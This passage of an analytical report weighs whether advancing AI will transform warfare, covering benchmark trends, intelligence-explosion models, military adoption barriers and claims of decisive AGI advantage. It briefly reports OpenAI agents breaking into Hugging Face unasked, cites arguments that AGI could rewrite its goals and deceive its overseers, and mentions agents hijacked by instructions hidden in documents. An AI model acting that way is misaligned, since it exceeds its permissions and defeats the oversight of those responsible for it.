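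*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) draws a general conclusion from such limits. On the view it describes, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics is a reason to doubt that AI will soon enable rapid manufacturing. The paper applies this doubt only to the short term. The doubt would be considerably weaker if a model could reliably control general-purpose robots, because the shortage of welders would then become a shortage of robots, which factories can make.

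AI might also help a country get around production limits by changing what it builds. Ukraine can build so many drones mainly because small ones use cheap commercial parts that many workshops can assemble. A model could look for other weapons that are easy to produce, for example by redesigning a missile around components that car or phone factories already make, or by finding a substitute for a scarce material. This seems a more promising way for AI to increase output than designing a better version of a ship that only one shipyard can build.

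Pruet and colleagues mention how research once removed a shortage. Armies relied on natural saltpeter to make explosives, and German chemists reduced that dependence by learning to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. In 1909 Fritz Haber showed that the reaction worked, but the first full-scale plant didn't open until 1913, after engineers had solved problems such as building steel vessels that could withstand the pressure. An AI might make a comparable discovery in an afternoon and help design the plant within a week, but the country would still need a site, steel and a construction crew. If robots were to do the building, an existing factory would have to make them first.

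## Could a jump in capability make today's evidence misleading?

Much of the skeptical case rests on the inference that because AI has changed war only modestly so far, it will probably change war only modestly later. Such inferences are usually sound, but they fail when a technology has to reach some level of performance before it matters much, because until then it looks like a failure.

Cannon had a poor record for most of a century before siege guns began to take cities in large numbers. In AI research, Pruet and colleagues recall that in 2006 researchers found it very hard to train neural networks with more than two hidden layers, the stages of calculation between a network's input and its output. In 2012, a University of Toronto team trained a network with eight layers that clearly beat earlier systems at recognizing images. The team expected better results from faster chips and larger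 datasets alone. A skeptic's forecast based on the failures seen in 2006 would have been wrong by 2012, even though the evidence was accurate.

Planners can also prepare for a leap that never comes, as the US Army did with its atomic battle groups. It therefore helps to know which levels of performance would change the outcome. For military AI, four capability thresholds matter most:

- reliability high enough for people to let a system work unsupervised
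- cost low enough for mass use
- removal of the last human step in a job, so that people no longer set its pace
- AI that speeds up AI research

AI that speeds up AI research would make capability itself grow faster. The other thresholds can cause a sudden change in use even if capability grows steadily.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

Suppose an agent plans supply convoys. Each plan takes 20 steps, such as checking stocks, assigning trucks and choosing a route, and one mistake ruins the plan. If each step independently has a chance p of success, the chance of a good plan is p²⁰.

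| Reliability per step | Chance of a good plan |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Now suppose developers halve the error rate per step every year, starting from 20%. The share of good plans would rise from about 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78% over the next four years. An officer who required at least 75% before relying on the agent would reject it in four annual tests and accept it in the fifth. The four rejections would look like proof that the technology didn't work, although its error rate had halved every year.

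Similarly, on AISI's 32-step simulated network, Mythos Preview averaged only six more steps than Claude Opus 4.6, but it was the first model to finish the network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, and real mistakes often aren't. An agent might misread one order in ten and get every step of that plan wrong, but make no mistakes on the other nine. Its reliability per step would still be 90%, but it would produce a good plan 90% of the time instead of 12%. When mistakes cluster like this, the jump is smaller than in the table.

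Error correction changes the result even more. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, an error rate of 10% per step becomes 1%, and the share of good plans rises from 12% to 82%. The agent could therefore cross the threshold without getting any better at the steps themselves. But it would have to know when it was wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues found no consistent improvement in that ability. The mistake would also have to be reversible, as when a convoy takes the wrong road but not when a missile hits the wrong building. Unsupervised use should therefore come sooner for planning and paperwork than for weapons.

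### Cost and the last human step

A steady fall in price can have the same effect. Suppose an intelligence agency's analyst costs $60 an hour and takes ten minutes to read an intercepted message, so each message costs $10. If the price of a model that reads equally well falls from $80 a message to $20, the agency will keep using people because they are still cheaper. If the price falls fourfold again, to $5, the agency has good reason to give the model most of the reading. At five cents, a budget of $1 million would cover 20 million messages instead of the 100,000 that people could read, including messages that nobody would have looked at before.

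The price of computing also affects what a test can reveal. Since late 2024, developers have built models that can use more computing power to reason before they answer. Pruet and colleagues point out that models can do many tasks with more reasoning that they fail with little, which makes it harder to know what a model can do. An ability might exist for a year at a price no army would pay, then spread quickly once the price falls.

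They also estimate that the US has more than five million specialized AI chips, enough to produce in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. Output on that scale has not yet changed the foundations of national power. Either the models aren't capable enough, they write, or nobody has found the right way to use them at that scale. They compare the second possibility to early electric factories, whose owners simply replaced a central source of mechanical power with electricity. If AI is at a similar stage, today's modest effects partly reflect how organizations use the models, and better methods could increase those effects without better models.

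Removing the last human step can make an even sharper difference. Suppose staff need 60 minutes to develop a target and an officer needs three minutes to approve it:

| Staff work | Approval | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 3 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 36 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 minutes 36 seconds |
| 3.6 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 minutes 3.6 seconds |
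| 3.6 seconds | None | 3.6 seconds |

A thousandfold improvement in the software makes the whole process only about 21 times faster if the officer stays in it. Removing the officer then makes it a further 50 or so times faster in one step. A military that always keeps the officer will never collect evidence of what happens without one.

This threshold depends on permission as well as ability, since a government could remove the officer while the software was still mediocre or keep the officer even if the software were excellent. The gain from removing the officer also disappears if another step is slower. If a battery takes 20 minutes to reload its launchers, cutting three minutes from approval won't let it fire more missiles. Removing people should therefore matter most in work with few physical steps, such as cyber operations and AI research.

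### Do capabilities themselves jump?

These examples are based on the assumption that capability improves steadily, but scores on single benchmarks often improve unevenly. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the start of September.

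Part of such a rise can come from the software around the model. On the same day, the foundation also tested Astra with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view, and it scored 99.9%. The foundation uses Astra's lower score, 62.7%, to compare it with other models. The 37-point gap means that a model armed forces already own could improve a great deal when someone writes better software for it.

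Broader measures have risen much more evenly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Its top score rose 16.5 points, from 125.8 to 142.3, in the 21 months between GPT-4 (March 2023) and o1 (December 2024). It rose another 24.7 points, to 167, in the next 21 months, up to the release of GPT-6 Astra. Progress was about 50% faster in the second period, but the index shows no jump in 2026 comparable to the one on ARC-AGI-3.

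The two results are compatible. A single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, so scores stay near zero until models reach that range, climb quickly through it and then flatten near 100%. An index that combines many benchmarks always includes some whose scores are climbing quickly, so the individual jumps average out. However, nobody knows whether a one-point gain on the index represents as much improvement at 167 as it did at 126.

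METR's time horizons also follow a steady pattern, but one of exponential growth. At a 50% success rate, which gives much longer horizons than 80% does, METR estimated 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. (A correction in March 2026 lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth.) It estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled at least eight times in about three years.

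The doubling time has changed too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated it at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019, while later estimates by AISI and Anthropic are around four months. Even steady doubling would surprise people who think in hours rather than doublings. If a model can complete 12-hour tasks and its horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a 40-hour planning task in about seven months, after years in which the task was far out of reach.

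However, METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, because its current tasks don't test longer horizons well. Its chart therefore could not have clearly shown any sudden acceleration in the second half of 2026. AISI's cyber tasks have a similar limit. The steady trends are good evidence against a jump before 2026, but weaker evidence about what has happened since.

Researchers had an earlier version of this argument about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities, such as arithmetic with several digits, that seemed absent in smaller models and appeared rather suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring caused much of the effect. Many tests gave credit only when the whole answer was right. Under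 that scoring, a model that improves from 60% to 90% accuracy on each digit goes from getting about 8% of five-digit answers right to about 59%. When the researchers gave partial credit, the sudden improvements mostly became gradual.

That finding helps people forecasting ability, because partial scores show progress before full scores do. It is less reassuring to people who have to use the answers. A grid reference with one wrong digit sends the shell to the wrong place, so a gunner would see a sudden jump in usable references even if a researcher scoring single digits saw steady improvement.

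### AI that improves AI

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three doctrines. In the dominance doctrine, the first to build superintelligence overpowers everyone else; in the extinction doctrine, people lose control of it; and in the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many jobs without overturning the international order. Supporters of the first two expect AI to take over AI research and then improve extremely fast, while supporters of the third expect slower progress. If AI does little to speed up its own improvement, a sudden leap to superintelligence becomes much less likely.

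In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, which they define as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes the paper. The group reasons that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, while developers can run many copies of an AI system in parallel. Full automation could therefore add the equivalent of millions of researchers, and these AI systems would then help build better successors.

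The group cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. It also cites OpenAI's report that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the company employees signed in a personal capacity and lists reasons the group gives for why an intelligence explosion might not happen, including hardware limits, work that is hard to automate fully and diminishing returns to research.

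The company figures need some care, partly because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led. Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. AI doing 26% of the work also doesn't necessarily make progress 26% faster, because the work left to people may limit the overall speed, as Demirer and colleagues found in software.

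Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating without more researchers or more computing power. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. By one measure, training a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 700 times less by 2026. Better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They can make further improvements easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable models, which then help with the research. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

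a + (b × c) > 1

Each letter shows how much one quantity rises, in percent, when another rises by 1%:

- a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement
- b is the effect of better algorithms on the capability of the models
- c is the effect of more capable models on the rate of improvement

In an invented example where a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the total is 0.8 and progress slows. By the time algorithms are ten times as efficient, the growth rate has fallen by about 37%. If c rises to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and progress speeds up, but the growth rate is only about 26% higher after the same tenfold improvement. With a total of 2, it would be ten times higher. An explosion therefore requires a loop a good deal stronger than the minimum needed for progress to speed up.

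Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate the actual figure at roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. This suggests that the loop was not strong enough to sustain acceleration in September 2026, although they think the figure has been rising and stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. The loop could also weaken again if research runs short of people, data or computing power for experiments.

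Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, seem much more confident. In their simple simulation, growth heads toward infinity within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. But that result assumes full automation of software research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far the present loop is from sustaining itself. Halperin worked on both papers, and both could be right. The important disagreement is over how quickly AI can take over the remaining research tasks.

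In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds growth toward infinity harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. He emphasizes the time each generation of AI takes to produce the next. Suppose each new generation doubles capability. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times add up to a year, and capability would in theory become infinite by then. If every generation takes six months, capability doubles only twice a year. Developers can shorten a training run but can't reduce it to nothing, and this physical limit would prevent infinite growth even if AI did all the research. Growth could still be faster than exponential, which might be enough to make a military plan obsolete.

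Outside observers also can't always tell from the speed of AI progress whether it is self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a system in which AI self-improvement starts to amplify itself before progress visibly accelerates. In the same model, progress can be fast without amplification, for instance because research was already productive. Improvements that spread between organizations can make the field as a whole self-amplifying even if no single company is.

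Faster AI research might also do less for armed forces than for AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI algorithms more efficient, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop in AI research could improve the narrow kind faster than the broad kind. A model that was very good at shortening training runs could still confuse a truck with a launcher on radar if its developers had no suitable radar images. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the most extreme risks seriously, similarly argues that better performance on general tasks may not help with the activities that hold research back, and that a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself".

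### Zweibelson's break with existing strategy

Zweibelson draws the most far-reaching conclusion about war, comparing the effect of AGI to Nazi Germany invading Poland with stealth bombers and fighters as advanced as the F-35. He uses "AGI" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds people in all relevant areas, which most writers would call superintelligence. He imagines an AI that can write one doctoral dissertation as good as a human one. Its owners could run a thousand copies, then a million, and use their discoveries to improve the AI. He thinks AI might go from matching people to far surpassing them in less than a year, and that a century of technological progress could then take a decade.

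Zweibelson argues that AGI differs in kind from earlier weapons. A nuclear bomb does only what its designers built it to do, he argues, while AGI could change its own purposes and deceive the people in charge of it. Existing strategy assumes that people choose the ends of a war and use tools to pursue them. Zweibelson proposes a new theory, called techno-eschatology, because he thinks AGI could bring a final conflict after which war as people know it no longer exists. He describes a "phantasmal" war in which AGI attacks a society's shared sense of reality, so that its soldiers never leave their barracks. By the 2030s or, at the latest, the 2040s, he writes, "virtually everything understood today about modern warfare will no longer be relevant".

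If a country gained a century of military technology on its rivals, the record of drones in Ukraine would be a poor guide to its next war. But this scenario starts with rapid AI self-improvement, which Zweibelson himself calls hypothetical in a note. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that this process had not begun by September 2026. The comparison with Germany also overlooks the difference between having a design and being able to build and maintain it. In 1938, complete drawings of an F-35 would have been of little use to a country without computer chips, modern alloys or mechanics who understood the engine.

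His point about purposes is stronger, and it doesn't require a jump in capability. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, yet they pursued something nobody had asked for. Military theorists can reasonably ask how to command a weapon that does this. But this doesn't mean the older frameworks stop working altogether. Even if an AGI planned the campaign, supplies would still have to cross a sea, and a government would still have to decide whether to surrender.

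### What would count as evidence

Zweibelson complains that skeptics put up new barriers about as fast as AI breaks through the old ones. A skeptic can complain in turn that anyone who appeals to a future discontinuity can explain away every present failure, because the drone that missed, the invented unit number and the unfinished software all came before the jump. Fearon has a related objection to arguments that assume a superintelligence can do anything. Phantasmal war is the extreme case. Zweibelson expects the losers not to notice that they have lost, so no observation could show that such a war wasn't happening.

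A forecast becomes testable when it has a date. Suppose a planner gives a 50% chance to a jump in capability within the next five years, with each year equally likely, and a 50% chance to no jump. After three years without one, the chance of a jump in the remaining two should fall to about 29%. If the planner had predicted only that a jump would come one day, three years without one would barely lower the estimate. Zweibelson gives dates but adds that AGI forecasts may be off by a decade or two.

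Even forecasts with specific dates may not settle the argument about AI research. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop that CSET held in July 2025 for AI developers, academics and officials. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress toward very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Because the groups had different assumptions about how AI research works, new data might not lead them to agree. Toner and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, partly because it could begin inside a company with few visible effects.

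Armed forces have to plan in the meantime. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Pruet and colleagues call one result "false stability", where doing nothing seems prudent because the future is unclear, until a sudden change forces decisions in a crisis. Agreeing in advance on what would change their minds would help skeptics and their critics avoid this.

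| Threshold | Would support a coming jump | Would support the skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised reliability | Agents finish long staff tasks almost every time, including when testers try to deceive them | Single steps improve, but new errors and enemy deception keep whole tasks unreliable |
| Mass use | As prices fall, armed forces take on work that nobody did before | As prices fall, armed forces do the same work for less money |
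| Last human step | Forces that remove a human approval achieve far more in exercises | Results barely change, because ammunition, fuel or repairs set the pace |
| AI research | Each point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by more than 15%, and the index speeds up without more staff or computing power | The return stays near 9%, and the index slows when staff and computing power stop growing |

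The evidence on AI research is the hardest to interpret. If the index kept rising by about 15 points a year while AI did more and more of the research, a skeptic could conclude that AI's help made little difference. But research might also have been getting harder, and progress might have slowed without that help. To distinguish between these explanations, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

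Companies now publish such figures voluntarily and unevenly. In their September paper, Hinton, Bengio and others say they want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require regular reports. Despite doubts about who did the rating, Anthropic's 26% figure would be a useful starting point if the company kept publishing the number using the same method.

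## Would more capable AI spread through armed forces any faster?

AI has no effect in war until armed forces use it, however capable it becomes, and using it takes more than buying it. Armed forces have to write doctrine, negotiate contracts, connect the AI to existing systems and train units, and commanders have to trust it enough to plan around it. This can take years, so a technology's military effects can lag far behind its abilities. Skeptics who make this argument can accept every test result from 2026 and still expect armies to look much the same in 2030.

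### Money and reorganization

Adoption-capacity theory explains why some armed forces take up an innovation before others. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and a military that can change its recruiting, training or operations to use it. An expensive innovation that fits existing units should spread mainly among rich states. If an innovation is cheap but requires reorganization, a flexible force may adopt it before a richer one does.

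The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe an organization's flexibility directly. In an exchange on H-Diplo, an online forum for scholars, critics of Horowitz's study of the spread of suicide bombing object that he measured terrorist groups' flexibility by their age. They think size is a better measure. The choice would matter for AI too, since a large army's new drone branch would count as flexible if judged by its age but not if judged by the army's size.

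A later article, Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), covers only narrow AI. It compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which made many other things possible, rather than to a particular weapon. In one of its scenarios, commercial companies drive progress, so AI spreads quickly between armed forces and narrows the gap between strong and weak ones.

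### What happened with electricity

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2021) doubt that scenario. In *Engines of Power*, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and brings the most benefit when other technologies change around it. They expect such a technology to raise military power late, through many modest applications and a more productive economy.

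The electrification of factories shows why adopting a new technology takes so long. Owners who only replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919, but the full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s, about four decades after the first practical generators.

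Armed forces were slow too. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to make it part of its operations. Captains had been in command of their ships at sea, and radio let officials on land give them orders. Acquiring the equipment wasn't enough, either. Russia was the first to jam radio in combat, against Japan in 1904, but it had a weak electrical industry and few trained people. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines, and the Germans could listen to Russian orders. Russia stayed much closer to Britain in submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, so Ding and Dafoe conclude that general backwardness doesn't explain the gap in electrification.

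If AI follows the same timetable from the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that they rely on a single historical case and that adoption may be getting faster. Electrification also required new power stations and wiring, while AI can run on computers and networks that armed forces already have. A single application can also matter long before the technology as a whole does. The Prussian army's efficient telegraph helped it mobilize quickly in 1870, when industry had hardly begun to use electric power. The 2050s are therefore a better forecast of when AI will have changed most of what armies do than of when it will first affect a war.

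### Eight barriers in the US military

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Steckler's August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, industry and universities, and drew on his own service as an Army aviation officer. His main case study is autonomous drones.

| Barrier | Evidence that Steckler gives |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object detectors that can run on small onboard computers do about 30% worse than laboratory versions |
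| Culture | The Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones for a decade, although units began leaving the drones behind when they went to war |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator program promised thousands of autonomous drones within two years and delivered hundreds |
| Politics | Congressional committees repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones to fund a better one |
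| Industry | Chinese drones hold 90% of the US commercial market, and American weapons makers face limits on Chinese parts |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, a robotic helicopter, flew a year after its 2012 contract but wasn't cleared for operations until 2019 |
| Integration | During the 2024 fighting with the Houthis, a warship captain put off an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat |
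| Oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

Steckler finds that the US military's AI still consists "mostly of narrow applications" that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These systems greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes on Iran, but in his view they didn't change how the United States fights.

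The Army's experience with the Shadow drone shows how military culture can work against a new technology. In Iraq in 2006, a task force teamed drones with helicopters, and one of its commanders says this raised the success rate of missions from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army later tried to repeat the idea with the Shadow, which took longer to launch than an Apache and couldn't fly in the same weather. The Army kept the pairing until 2025, partly because officers had few ways to report that it didn't work. Steckler's own squadron won an award in 2021, in part for its dedication to the project.

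However, the crews who left their Shadows behind were right about the drone, and they might have responded differently to a better one. The study also covers physical drones in the most detail, and Steckler counts these among the hardest kinds of AI to adopt. He expects software to be easier to build and scale, although it would still face problems of trust, testing and computing power.

One drone in the study spread quickly. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a contract in the summer of 2025 for a cheap attack drone, the LUCAS, which was flying in combat less than a year later. Its designers had copied Iran's Shahed, so the Pentagon was buying a type of weapon that had already proved effective in war.

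### The Pentagon's order to move faster

In a January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, tried to remove many of these barriers by order. It set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including drone swarms, agents for battle management and GenAI.mil, a service that offers commercial models to three million staff. Officials who refuse a data request from the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. The department wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

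It also tells the AI office to make the newest models available within 30 days of their public release. The faster AI improves, the further behind a given delay leaves an armed force. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, an armed force that takes a year to approve each model will be using one that can handle tasks only an eighth as long as the newest model can. With a 30-day delay, its model could handle tasks about 84% as long.

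GenAI.mil launched the month before the memorandum came out, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. DefenseMirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy* lists Google and xAI among the suppliers of GenAI.mil's models. Since then, the Pentagon has signed agreements with eight companies for classified work and used Maven with language models in the war against Iran.

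Usage figures can overstate this progress. By June, one Pentagon network was processing 1.5 billion words a day, but that is an average of only 500 words for each of the three million staff, and a few programs reading long documents could account for most of the total. The first demonstrations of the seven projects were due in July, and Steckler's finding that AI use was still mostly narrow came a month later.

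The order also has legal limits. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy engineering officer's guide for program managers, compares the demand for wartime speed with the binding provisions of the 2026 defense authorization act. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive those provisions or the older law that requires field tests of weapons "under realistic combat conditions".

### Companies as a check

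Private companies can adopt AI without rules of engagement or votes in Congress, so their experience helps show how much of the delay is specific to armed forces. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) discusses Census data on AI use by US firms, which reached 22% in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier. At that pace, half of firms would use AI by early 2031, though adoption often speeds up once a technology becomes familiar.

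Larger companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of all the companies surveyed reported any effect on operating profit, about the same share as the year before. Models improved greatly over that year, so better models don't seem to have brought quick results to many more companies.

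The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts how many companies see an effect, and the effect could have grown at companies that already saw one. The newest models also had little time to make a difference. Profit can stay flat even when AI works, because competitors who all cut their costs may pass the savings on to customers. Similarly, rival armed forces could both become faster without either gaining an advantage.

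### What better AI could speed up

A capable agent could reduce the reorganization that Horowitz considers necessary for adoption. Older software often needed a special connection to each system it worked with, but an agent that can use a logistics program through the same screens as a clerk may need little more than an account and permission. Upgrades can also be quick. Claude could speed up work as soon as it was added to Maven, because the slower work of training users and connecting many sources of data was done in the years before.

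But an agent that fits easily into an office may change little, just as an electric motor changed little when it simply replaced a steam engine. If the agent fills in the same forms faster, the same people still have to read and sign them. The Pentagon's memorandum addresses this by defining an "AI-first" force as one that redesigns its work as if today's AI had existed when people first planned it. Horowitz's theory predicts that large organizations will find this kind of change hard.

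| Barrier | What more capable AI could improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Perception, navigation and reasoning | Limits on the weight and power a small drone can carry |
| Culture | Trust, if systems visibly work | Careers that depend on older weapons |
| Bureaucracy | Drafting and checking contracts | Disputes over who controls the money |
| Politics | Very little | Votes, lobbying over jobs and public protest |
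| Industry | Product design and factory planning | Shortages of parts and skilled workers |
| Testing | Simulated trials, run in large numbers | Live trials and the law that requires them |
| Integration | Training and links to old software | Time for units to practice together |
| Oversight | Legal and intelligence checks before a strike | The authority to approve it |

AI could help most where the obstacle is a large amount of skilled office work. An Army project manager said in 2024 that the service's data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabeled, and a language model could do much of the sorting. But it couldn't recover data that nobody kept, and the Navy captures only a tiny share of the data its warships produce, according to the technology chief of a Navy AI task force.

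Replicator's main problems came from divided authority, which better contract drafting wouldn't have fixed. The program had no budget line of its own, so its money came through the Army, Navy and Air Force, which insisted on their usual contracts. A committee of officers from the different branches chose the drones, and two separate offices managed the purchase of a single model. Changing who had a say would take a decision by someone with power over all the services, and even then Congress might object.

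### Where better AI could meet more resistance

Some barriers to adoption could grow as AI improves. The captains who disliked radio objected to what it did well. An AI that planned operations better than a general's staff would threaten the staff's jobs and the general's standing far more than a chatbot that wrote poor memos, and both might find many plausible reasons to delay adopting it.

Classified networks pose a similar problem. An agent becomes more useful as it gains access to more files, but intelligence agencies divide up their secrets so that one leak can't expose everything. A highly capable agent with wide access could do great damage if an enemy took control of it through instructions hidden in a document, so security officers would have good reason to give a better agent less access. The agent also has to run on computers inside protected facilities. The Pentagon has asked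 Congress for $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure, but buildings take years to finish even when they are funded.

Testing gets harder as a system becomes more general, because there is more to test. For each kind of task, roughly 300 trials without a failure would support confidence in an error rate below 1%, so an agent that does 50 kinds of task would need about 15,000 trials. If a new model came out every month, testers would have to repeat them all each time. Computers can run many of these trials at once, but people still have to decide what counts as a failure and check that the simulation resembles war. In May 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of its operational testing office by nearly three-quarters. That could speed up adoption at first, but a few bad failures would make commanders less willing to trust the next system.

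### War, and forces built from scratch

War can remove barriers to adoption that better technology can't. Ukraine cut its approval time for new uncrewed systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks. If a cheap drone fails, one soldier told Steckler, "we simply stop using it". Steckler expects a total war to remove political and bureaucratic obstacles sooner than shortages of parts. But rushed weapons can be unreliable. In the Second World War, the United States put the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy.

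A war may also end before a military can adopt a new system. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, a proven aircraft with experienced instructors available. The first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to use them consistently. Agents that could learn to use a new system on their own would avoid part of this delay, since developers can copy a trained agent thousands of times, while every pilot has to learn separately.

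Such agents also show a weakness in the adoption argument, which draws mostly on historical cases where people had to change how they worked. A state with very capable AI might leave its existing units alone and build a new force beside them, mostly of machines, with no old habits to overcome. Ukraine took a small step in this direction in 2024, when it created a separate branch for uncrewed systems, although people still run it.

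Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say supporters of a race to AGI commonly assume that a huge economic and technological lead would turn into military superiority. The record of slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that this would happen quickly through existing armies, but a weaker reason if AGI could staff a new force itself. The state would still need a legislature willing to fund that force, commanders with the legal authority to use it, and factories that could build it.

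## Would the first state with AGI gain a decisive military advantage?

A state that could staff a new force with machines would avoid much of the slow work of reforming its existing one. Some writers conclude that the first state to build AGI could defeat or coerce any rival with acceptable losses. Governments that believe this have a reason to race to build AGI, and perhaps to attack a rival that seems about to build it first.

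### The case for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, bases his case on the 1991 Gulf War. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he recalls that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet a US-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. The technology was easy to understand and included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

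Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could open a gap like that very quickly. Billions of automated scientists and engineers might fit a century of military progress into less than ten years, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. Robot factories would also let the leader build billions of drones. He thinks even a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI improved itself fast enough, because the leader could hack a rival's forces and shut them down.

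*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". The paper distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance as well. The paper compares a state that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

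Two Chinese officers, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University, also considered the idea in a January 2025 essay on AGI in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper. Hu was the chief designer of the Chinese military's first large computer wargaming system. They report a common view that today's large models only improve existing weapons, and they compare the hopes for such models to earlier hopes for cyberwarfare, which they consider somewhat exaggerated. They expect AGI to be different because it would speed up science. They also expect it to produce autonomous weapons that are strong in attack and hard to defend against, and they say the weaker side in a war might never get a chance to act.

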